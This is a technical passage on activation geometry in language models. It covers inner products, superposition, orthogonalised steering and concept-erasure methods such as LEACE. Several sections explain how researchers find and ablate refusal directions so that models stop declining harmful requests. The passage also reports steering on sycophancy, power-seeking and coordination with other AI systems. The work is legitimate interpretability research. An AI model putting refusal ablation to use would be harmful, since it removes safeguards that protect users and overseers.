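This freedom exists where two linear maps meet with nothing nonlinear between them. An attention score, for instance, is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector (unrelated to the keys in knowledge editing). Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. Yao and colleagues prove that no inner product on the queries or keys alone stays the same under all such changes. Many models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale each pair separately, which can still change the cosine between two keys.

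The choice of inner product affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored attention keys based on their cosine similarity to other keys. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

The same freedom exists between the final activation and the output matrix, which holds one vector per word. A word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that multiplying the word vectors by A and the final activations by A⁻ᵀ preserves every logit. The training loss depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it does not determine the inner product. In a typical transformer, however, the final activation comes out of a normalisation layer, so making this change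 exactly requires an extra matrix after that layer.

The basis of the residual stream can't be changed as freely, because RMSNorm divides each activation by a number proportional to its ordinary length. Suppose the layer from the example first scales its input to length one. The activations (3, 4) and (4, −3) then give outputs of 2 and 1. After the change of basis, the activations are (7, 4) and (1, −3) and the outputs are 1.24 and 1.58, so the second output is now larger. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the ratios between all lengths, and they also preserve angles. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so a rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

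Normalisation thus gives ordinary angles a special role in the residual stream, but it does not make orthogonal edits safe there.

In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out most changes of basis but still allows rescaling. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but it doubles one entry of every key used in knowledge editing and so quadruples that entry's variance. An eigenvalue of 0.004 along this entry becomes 0.016, which is above the cutoff of 0.01 below which Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues as zero. The choice of scale therefore affects an approximate null space, though not an exact one.

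### The causal inner product

The training loss does not determine the inner product, so Park and colleagues choose one based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because every combination is possible, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

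Park and colleagues estimate it from the output matrix as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where γ is the vector of a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors. For example, let the vectors for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" be (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), up to length. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under this inner product the two directions are orthogonal.

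The choice of inner product affects which vector an engineer should add. Adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 2 relative to "king". Multiplying the gender direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (1, −1). Adding this vector instead still raises "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but leaves the difference between "roi" and "king" unchanged.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

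- A causal inner product exists.
- There are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, and their directions span the space.
- For a randomly chosen word, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated.

Even then, the assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for simplicity and say they have no principle for choosing them.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, apart from groups of related concepts such as verb forms. After "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but not in Gemma-2B. Their analysis does not cover intermediate layers, where most steering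 takes place.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) dispute what such orthogonality reveals. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to whitening, a change of basis that makes the covariance matrix the identity. They found that whitening also made words for joy nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Arbitrary categories of words like "toaster" and "penguin" gave the same pattern, and so did random, untrained word vectors. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words mean.

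This objection is stronger against the claim that the geometry reflects meaning than against the use of the formula for editing. The vector for one concept shifts the logits of another in proportion to their causal inner product. A small product therefore means a small side effect at the final layer, even if whitening would have made the product small for any two concepts.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested a different use of whitening, which was to carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time. A fake matrix with the same eigenvalues but random directions won 51.0% of the time, so the directions in the real matrix gave no measurable benefit.

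### Why ordinary angles often work anyway

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the near-orthogonality in LLaMA-2. It models each word as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, some of which the context reveals. Suppose the context reveals that the next word is French, and this does not change the odds of "female" against "male". A model with correct probabilities must then keep the difference between their logits the same. The shift that this information causes in the final activation is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the word vectors for "female" and "male".

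This first step relates a shift in the activation to a difference between word vectors, and it holds in every basis. A second step, which depends on training, is needed to show that the word-vector directions of two concepts are orthogonal to each other. To raise the dot product of two vectors u and v, gradient descent adds some of each to the other. If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), adding half of each to the other gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which raises the cosine from 0 to 0.8. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the training problem, each concept's activation direction and word-vector direction become parallel in the limit. If they do become parallel, the orthogonality from the first step also holds between word-vector directions.

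In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2 the directions aligned only partially, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions can fail in real models. Their simulations also produced nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that depended on each other, so orthogonality does not show that two concepts are unrelated.

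### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

Activations along two orthogonal directions can still be correlated, because correlation depends on the distribution of activations as well as on the directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations x, the covariance between v·x and r·x is vᵀΣr. Orthogonal directions are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For example, if half of all activations are (1, 1) and the other half are (−1, −1), the two axes are orthogonal but the coordinates are perfectly correlated. LEACE whitens activations before projecting, so what it removes depends on correlations rather than ordinary angles.

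Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in three dimensions. Its coordinates lie along orthogonal directions and are uncorrelated, because each is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the others are. But their squares add up to 1, so if the first coordinate is 0.8, the second must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. In d dimensions, the correlation between the squares of two coordinates is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 here but only about −0.0002 in 4,096 dimensions.

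Teneggi and Sulam (2024) show in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even when the classifier's weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. They propose testing for independence statistically rather than inferring it from orthogonality.

An edit can leave r·x unchanged even when the coordinates of x are not independent. If every activation in training is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two coordinates are perfectly correlated. With r = (0, 1), adding (−2, 0) to (1, 1) gives (−1, 1) and leaves r·x at 1. But (−1, 1) never occurred in training, and nothing in training determined how later layers should respond to it.

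### Near-orthogonality

If two vectors in d dimensions have random entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d, both have length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine. It is a sum of d random terms, each 1/d or −1/d, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is √d × 1/d = 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a very small cosine is weak evidence that the vectors were designed to be separate.

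Larger cosines soon become unlikely by chance. Garg and colleagues use a bound under which the probability that the cosine exceeds μ in magnitude is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). For μ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this is less than 1 in 300 million. For directions spread evenly over the space, a cosine of 0.1 would therefore indicate a real relationship, even though it may look close to orthogonal. But real activations often vary mainly in far fewer directions. If the learned directions are confined to 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, chance alone typically produces cosines of about 0.1.

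Small overlaps also add up. If 10,000 of them have magnitude 1/64 and random signs, their sum is typically √10,000/64, or about 1.6. If all the signs agree, it is about 156. Even with random signs, reading out a feature of strength 1 while 10,000 others of the same strength are present would therefore typically give more noise than signal. With 100 others, the noise would be about 0.16. The same arithmetic applies to stored facts whose keys overlap.

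### Superposition

A space can hold many more directions if they are allowed to overlap slightly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions with pairwise cosines below a fixed limit can grow exponentially with the dimension. For a limit of 0.1, the bound above guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

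The overlaps cause interference. Each direction in the pentagon has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two directions, so if only one feature is present, with strength 1, it produces false readings of those sizes for the other four. Subtracting 0.4 from each reading and then applying a ReLU removes all four false readings. This works only if few features are present at once, because a feature's two neighbours can together push its reading above the threshold when it is absent.

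The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition both by overlapping directions and by what a given kind of decoder can recover. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k² for linear readout but can grow roughly as k for nonlinear methods, up to logarithmic factors in both cases.

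An edit can disturb this filtering. Suppose the pentagon's features are numbered 1 to 5 in order, feature 1 points along (1, 0), and only feature 2 is present. The activation is then (0.31, 0.95). Ablating feature 1's direction leaves (0, 0.95), which raises the readout of feature 3 from 0.31 to 0.56. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the network wrongly detects feature 3.

Making an edit orthogonal to a protected feature does not generally prevent interference with other features. In the pentagon, the only directions orthogonal to feature 1 are (0, 1) and its opposite, and both overlap with all four other features. If the readouts of the protected features span the whole space, any nonzero change to the activation alters at least one of them. An engineer therefore has to choose which features to protect and rely on later layers to filter out changes to the rest.

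## Adding and removing directions while the model runs

A run-time edit needs a direction and a rule for changing activations along it. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers made two directions orthogonal and then measured whether editing along one still affected the other. Orthogonality often reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in any of these experiments.

### Finding and applying a direction

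The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another, a method called the difference of means. To find a refusal direction, Wollschläger and colleagues used 1,184 harmful requests, which a model should decline, and the same number of harmless ones. The difference of means includes everything that separates the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer or more formal, part of the direction represents length or formality, and an edit along it will change those too.

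The alternative is to search for a direction by its effects. Wollschläger and colleagues start with a random unit vector, run the model with the edit in place and improve the vector by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone. Their loss has a term for each of three aims:

- Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating it stops the model from refusing.
- Ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

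For the last aim, they compare the model's word probabilities with and without the ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets are identical. If two words each have probability 0.5 before the ablation, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

Researchers usually add a direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer. Ablation is repeated because later layers can write the component back into the residual stream after it is removed at one layer. The right strength for an addition depends on the model. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a median activation length at the steered layers of about 8 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 61,000 in Gemma 3 12B. The paper therefore sets each model's strength as a fraction of its median length,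 which comes to 5.2 for Llama and 3,039 for Gemma.

An edit can also set the component along a direction to a chosen value. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the activation x with x + (t − u·x)u, where u is a unit vector and t is the target value. Ablation is the case t = 0. Unlike an addition, this edit has no further effect when repeated.

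### Making directions orthogonal

Directions for related behaviours often have large positive cosines, so an edit along one also pushes activations along the other. Subtracting one vector's projection onto the other stops only one of the two edits from interfering. For example, u = (1, 0) and y = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, and subtracting y's projection onto u gives y′ = (0, 0.8). Adding y′ to an activation x doesn't change u·x, but adding u still changes y·x by 0.6.

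Removing the overlap from both vectors makes it possible to adjust u·x and y·x separately. The adjusted version of u is u′ = u − 0.6y = (0.64, −0.48), and u′·y = 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. Each adjusted vector is now orthogonal to the other original vector, which is all that separate adjustment requires. The two "orthogonalised" vectors are not orthogonal to each other, however. The cosine between y′ and u′ is −0.384/(0.8 × 0.8) = −0.6, and in general a cosine of c becomes −c.

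For larger sets of vectors, Wollschläger and colleagues use the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It goes through the vectors in order, subtracts from each its projections onto the ones already processed, and scales the result to length one. The resulting vectors are orthogonal to each other, but they depend on the order, because the first vector keeps its direction and later ones can change theirs substantially.

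Rescaling a vector to its original length after removing its overlap with another can affect an experiment's result. If two unit vectors have cosine c, removing the overlap from one leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). For c = 0.68 this length is 0.73, so restoring it to 1 makes the edit 1.36 times as strong along the remaining direction. A comparison at equal length therefore changes this strength as well as the angle.

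Wollschläger and colleagues also found sets of up to five mutually orthogonal refusal directions in every model they tested, and positively weighted mixtures of these directions also controlled refusal. An edit orthogonal to one refusal direction can still act along the others.

### Does ablating a direction weaken an orthogonal one?

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this. They took the difference-of-means direction for refusal, v, and used gradient descent to find another refusal direction, r, with r·v = 0. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests, once normally, once while ablating v and once while ablating r. At every layer, they recorded the cosine between the activation at the last token of each request and each direction they had not ablated.

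In Gemma 2 2B, these cosines differed from the ones in the normal run, so the directions were not independent. Ablating v lowered the cosine with r in the later layers, and ablating r lowered the cosine with v. The two directions were orthogonal where the ablation took place, but the layers between the ablation and the measurement mixed them.

Ablating v shortens x, which by itself increases the magnitude of x's cosine with r, the measure used in the experiment. If the cosine between x and v was 0.2, x keeps √(1 − 0.04) = 0.98 of its length, and its cosine with r grows by 2%. If the cosine with v was 0.5, the cosine with r grows by 15%. The experiment showed the other direction weakening despite this effect, so the later layers must have responded to the ablation.

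It is less clear how the later layers responded. Suppose r·x is 3 and the length of x is 10, which gives a cosine of 0.3. If an ablation lowers the cosine to 0.2 at a later layer, r·x may have fallen to 2 while the length stayed at 10, or r·x may still be 3 and the length may have grown to 15 because the layers wrote more along other directions. Tracking r·x as well as the cosine would distinguish these cases. The difference may matter little to the next layer, because normalisation makes its input along r proportional to the cosine, apart from a learned scaling of individual entries.

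### Representational independence

Because the right angle was not enough, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(r, xₗ) = cos(r, aₗ) and cos(v, xₗ) = cos(v, bₗ).

Here xₗ is the activation in a normal run, aₗ the activation in a run that ablates v, and bₗ the activation in a run that ablates r. Each ablated run removes its direction at every layer, so the comparison includes the effects of the removal on earlier layers.

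To find such directions, they add a term to the loss for gradient descent:

(1/n) Σₗ [(cos(r, xₗ) − cos(r, aₗ))² + (cos(v, xₗ) − cos(v, bₗ))²].

The sum runs over the first n layers, which are 90% of the total, because applying the term too close to the output restricts the model's predictions too much. The term has a weight of 200, while the other terms have weights of 1 or less.

This condition cannot hold exactly at the first ablated layer if r and v are orthogonal and x has a component along both, because ablating v shortens x and so changes its cosine with r. Exact independence at that layer would require r and v to overlap slightly. If x has a cosine of 0.2 with each direction, r·v would have to be about 0.02. The loss avoids the conflict by making the changes small rather than requiring them to be zero.

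With the extra term, ablating either direction in Gemma 2 2B barely changed the activations' cosine similarity with the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found further directions, each independent of all the earlier ones, although later directions tended to have less influence on refusal. Ablating several together affected refusal more than ablating one, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms.

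But the definition covers cosines, not outputs, so two ablations that satisfy it can still interact when an output depends on the product of the two components they remove.

### Side effects on other tasks

Ablating a refusal direction can also damage unrelated abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In this experiment, they compared the difference-of-means direction with one found by gradient descent without an orthogonality constraint.

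| Model | No edit | Difference-of-means direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Both ablations lowered the score in all seven models, but the drop was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction, probably because its loss includes a term that penalises changes in the answers to harmless requests. When Wollschläger and colleagues raised the weight of this term in Qwen 2.5 3B, the side effects kept shrinking until the weight reached four times its usual value. At higher weights, the direction lost much of its effect on refusal.

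On three other benchmarks, which cover science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge, neither ablation changed any score by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was an improvement in Llama 3 8B's mathematics score, from 63.5 to 66.2.

### What orthogonalised steering achieved in 2026

A harder test is to separate two behaviours that a model represents in similar ways. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong, but correct a wrong answer when it receives evidence. The direction for giving in is the average shift in activation when the user pushes back, and the direction for updating is the average shift when the model receives evidence. Across four datasets, the average cosine between the two directions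 ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, so suppressing one behaviour tends to suppress the other.

The steering experiments used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A setting counted as selective if the model gave in no more often than before and corrected more of its wrong answers, both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as a personal view. Of 36 settings, 5 were selective with the original vectors and 10 with orthogonalised vectors. The number fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 and rose in the other three models. The best setting for Gemma used the original vectors. It reduced giving in by 10.3 percentage points and raised the two correction rates by 6.2 and 9.9 points. With orthogonalised vectors, the same setting reduced giving in by 7.7 points and raised the correction rates by 6.2 and 8.6 points.

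The test set had only 120 questions, so a single answer could decide whether a setting was selective. For Llama 3.2, one question was worth 1.3 points on the updating measures, and all three of its selective settings gained exactly 1.3 points on both. The rise from 5 to 10 is therefore weak evidence that orthogonalisation helped.

In October 2026, Ogasawara and colleagues measured the interference between pairs of traits in finer detail, working mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. If two vectors are not orthogonal, setting the component along the second changes the component already set along the first. For example, take u = (1, 0), y = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 1). Setting y·x to 2 changes x to (1.36, 1.48). Setting u·x to 0 then changes x to (0, 1.48), which lowers y·x from 2 to about 1.18.

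Their solution is to write the part of x in the plane of the two vectors as z₁u + z₂y and to set z₁ and z₂ instead. Changing one coordinate doesn't change the other, so the order of the edits no longer matters. This helps only when an edit sets a value, because adding t to z₂ and converting back adds ty to the activation, which is ordinary steering.

For each trait, they calculated a score by subtracting the logit of the alternative answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait. They then varied the steering on a second trait and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score, which would be zero if there were no interference.

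| Edit | Average for related traits (cosines 0.62 to 0.87) | Wealth seeking while steering short-sightedness (cosine 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.508 | 0.571 |
| Setting dot products, measured trait first | 0.975 | 0.227 |
| Setting dot products, measured trait second | 0.355 | 0.211 |
| Setting coordinates, either order | 0.827 | 0.223 |

For related traits, setting coordinates reduced the interference by 45% compared with adding vectors. Compared with setting dot products, it mainly spread the interference more evenly. One of the two traits has to come first, and the average of 0.975 and 0.355 is 0.665, lower than 0.827.

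Adding the vector for short-sightedness moved the wealth score by 0.571, even though that vector was nearly orthogonal to the wealth vector, with a cosine of only 0.03. Adding the vector for power, whose cosine with the wealth vector was 0.73, moved the score by 0.776. The interference from the nearly orthogonal vector was therefore only about a quarter smaller.

The benefit of orthogonalisation also depended on the measure. Ogasawara and colleagues checked how far they could move one trait while steering another. On the logit scores, setting coordinates gave about twice the range of adding vectors (3.2 to 3.5 against 1.6 to 1.8), and setting dot products did nearly as well. When another language model rated generated replies from 0 to 10, setting dot products had almost no effect (a range of at most 0.2), and setting coordinates was only slightly better than adding vectors (2.2 to 3.3 against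 1.9 to 2.8). In Qwen3 8B, setting coordinates did better on the logit scores when the other trait was steered down, but adding vectors did better when it was steered up.

Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate. Llama 2 preferred the warmer of two answers on 61.5% of questions without steering. This fell to 26.5% when Ogasawara and colleagues steered it away from sycophancy. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised it to 30%, and setting coordinates raised it to 43%, still well below the unsteered rate. They also report 42% for an additive version of the coordinate method. Since a plain additive step in the new coordinates is the same as ordinary steering, the runs that gave 30% and 42% must have differed in some other way, such as the step size.

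Interference of this kind can affect safety. In November 2026, Lim and colleagues compared abstention, where a model declines because it cannot answer reliably, with refusal, where it declines because an answer would be unsafe. To find an abstention direction, they computed a difference of means on each of three datasets of unanswerable questions and took the main component the three differences shared. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

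Adding the abstention direction made the models abstain on 88–93% of general-knowledge questions that they had previously answered. It also raised abstention in small talk from 8–14% to 64–90%. Steering the other way reduced abstention but also weakened safety refusals in all three models, even though no harmful prompt had contributed to the abstention direction. A random direction of the same length had little effect on refusals.

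Lim and colleagues then removed the abstention direction's projection onto the refusal direction and rescaled the result to the original length. This roughly halved the abstention direction's effect on refusals in Qwen and Gemma but made almost no difference in Llama. The cosine between the two directions predicted the size of the reduction poorly. Gemma 2 9B and Tulu 3, a model built on the same base as Llama 3.1 8B, had cosines of 0.30 and 0.32, but the removal reduced the effect almost four times as much in Gemma 2.

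Some of the remaining effect could come from other refusal directions, since the projection removed the overlap with only one. The refusal direction may also have been a poor target, because Lim and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless prompts in different datasets. They note that it may partly represent differences in topic.

### Minimising the damage instead

A right angle protects one chosen direction exactly and ignores all the others. COAST, a steering method that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, introduced in May 2026, minimises the average disturbance to other features instead. Let h be the activation and x its steered version, both scaled to length one, and let d be the target direction. An engineer chooses the cosine that x should have with d. In three dimensions the vectors with this cosine form a circle,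 and COAST looks for the one with the smallest collateral damage,

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ].

The average E is taken over the directions f of all features except the target. After the edit, the activation is rescaled to its original length.

Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and the required cosine with d is 0.6. The only other feature has the direction f = (0.71, 0, 0.71), which overlaps with d. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and raises the dot product with f from 0 to 0.42. The vector (0.6, 0.53, −0.6) also has length one and the required cosine, but its dot product with f is still 0, so COAST would return this vector instead. The change from h is then orthogonal to f. When the features span the whole space, no nonzero change is orthogonal to all of them, so COAST can only balance the effects on different features.

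Since nobody can list all the features of a language model, Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations on reference text. Changes then count as more damaging along directions where activations are often large. This is a reasonable default, but a direction that a model rarely uses can still determine the output on the few inputs where the model uses it.

If Σ weights all directions equally, the best solution is to rotate h straight towards d, which is called Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp result and improves it in small steps that keep its length and its cosine with d fixed.

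Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with plain addition. Compared with Slerp, average accuracy ranged from 0.25 points lower to 0.33 points higher, depending on the model, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was the same or up to 0.11 lower. Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp also does. Models steered with COAST generated text only 0.9 to 4.0% more slowly than unsteered models.

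In Qwen 2.5 14B, collateral damage correlated strongly with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks (r below −0.9). But the comparison mixed steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage under almost any definition and also tends to lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that Σ weights each direction correctly. The near-tie with Slerp suggests that the weighting added little on these benchmarks.

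## Erasing a concept from a model's activations

Ablating one direction may leave traces of a concept along others. Concept erasure has the stricter goal of editing the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept in them. A linear classifier bases its prediction on a score a·x + b, where x is the activation. Engineers use concept erasure to stop a hiring model from relying on gender, for example, and researchers use it to test whether a model depends on a concept.

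### INLP, RLACE and SAL

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects the classifier's weight vector out of the activations. It then trains a new classifier on the resulting activations, and repeats this until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

One round of projection may not be enough to erase a concept. In an example from *LEACE*, four activations are equally common. The concept is present (z = 1) in (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and absent (z = −1) in (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second entry minus the first equals z, so a classifier with weights (−1, 1) is always right. Projecting out this direction gives (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) with the concept, and (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) without it. The averages with and without the concept still differ, so a new classifier can beat guessing. A second round removes the only remaining direction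 and leaves (0, 0) for every input.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. One test tried to erase a word's part of speech, a concept with 18 categories, from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT, an older language model. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

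RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) replaces the repetition with a game in which one player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other trains a linear classifier on the result. In the example, the best projection removes the second entry, because the activations with and without the concept then have the same average. *LEACE* compared how well the methods removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. RLACE reduced a classifier's accuracy nearly to chance with a small edit, and INLP did not. LEACE reduced it to chance and was about 100 times faster.

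SAL (spectral attribute removal) needs no training. It computes the covariance between the activations and the concept, then projects out the directions that covary with the concept. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Ablating a difference-of-means direction is therefore the same as applying SAL.

### Deriving the zero-covariance condition

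Let z be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of inputs with the concept. The best constant guess gives every input the probability p. A logistic classifier makes this guess when its weight vector a is zero, and the gradient of its average loss with respect to a is then

E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z).

If the covariance is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess. If it is zero, the gradient is zero too, and because the loss is convex, no linear classifier beats the constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this second result holds for every convex loss. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average activations, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

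An edit of the form Px + b changes the covariance from Cov(x, z) to P Cov(x, z). Writing Σxz for Cov(x, z), the condition is

PΣxz = 0.

Each row of P must be orthogonal to the directions in which the activations covary with the concept. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the edit with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

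r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Q keeps only the part of a whitened vector that lies along the columns of WΣxz. For a yes-or-no concept with c = Cov(x, z), and an invertible covariance matrix Σ of the activations, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

### Orthogonal after whitening, oblique before

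In the four-activation example, μ is zero and c is (0, 1). Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The formula therefore multiplies c by x₂ − x₁, which is z, so LEACE subtracts only the concept from the second entry, while SAL subtracts the whole entry.

| Activation | z | After one round of INLP | After SAL | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
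| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average squared change is 2 for SAL and 1 for LEACE. Both move activations only along c, but LEACE uses the first entry to estimate how much of the second entry is due to the concept.

Whitening turns (1, 2) into (0.45, 1.34), (1, 0) into (1.34, −0.45) and c into (−0.45, 0.89). Orthogonally projecting out the whitened c gives (0.89, 0.45) for both activations, and reversing the whitening gives (1, 1). In the original coordinates, the same edit is an oblique projection, because it moves points vertically onto the line x₁ = x₂, which is not perpendicular to that movement. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

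Ordinary orthogonality between two concepts therefore doesn't ensure that erasing one leaves the other readable. Suppose y = x₁ − z is a useful quantity. Its covariance with the activation is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to c. Before erasure, a linear readout recovers y exactly, as 2x₁ − x₂. SAL leaves the covariance with y unchanged but keeps only x₁, and the best linear prediction from x₁ explains half of y's variance. LEACE retains no more information about y, and it changes the covariance to (1, 1).

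### What the guarantee covers

LEACE and SAL guarantee a property called linear guardedness. This means that, on the data used to fit the eraser, no linear classifier applied to the edited layer can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

This guarantee applies to loss but not to accuracy. If three activations with the concept are −1, −1 and 2, and three without it are all 0, both averages are 0. A logistic classifier trained on them gives the activation zero weight. But the linear rule "below −0.5 means the concept is present" is right in five of the six cases.

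The guarantee is only approximate on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the concept's signal is strong, the squared difference that remains between the averages, measured after whitening, grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Doubling the examples therefore roughly halves it.

A classifier can also remain biased after erasure. *LEACE* tested a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

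### Nonlinear classifiers and later layers

A nonlinear classifier may still find the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates this in two dimensions, with two points in each group. For example, let the activations with the concept be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and those without it (2, −1) and (−2, −1). The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two entries are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the second entry to zero. This leaves 1 and −1 with the concept, and 2 and −2 without it. Both averages are now 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a classifier that checks whether the magnitude is below 1.5 identifies it every time.

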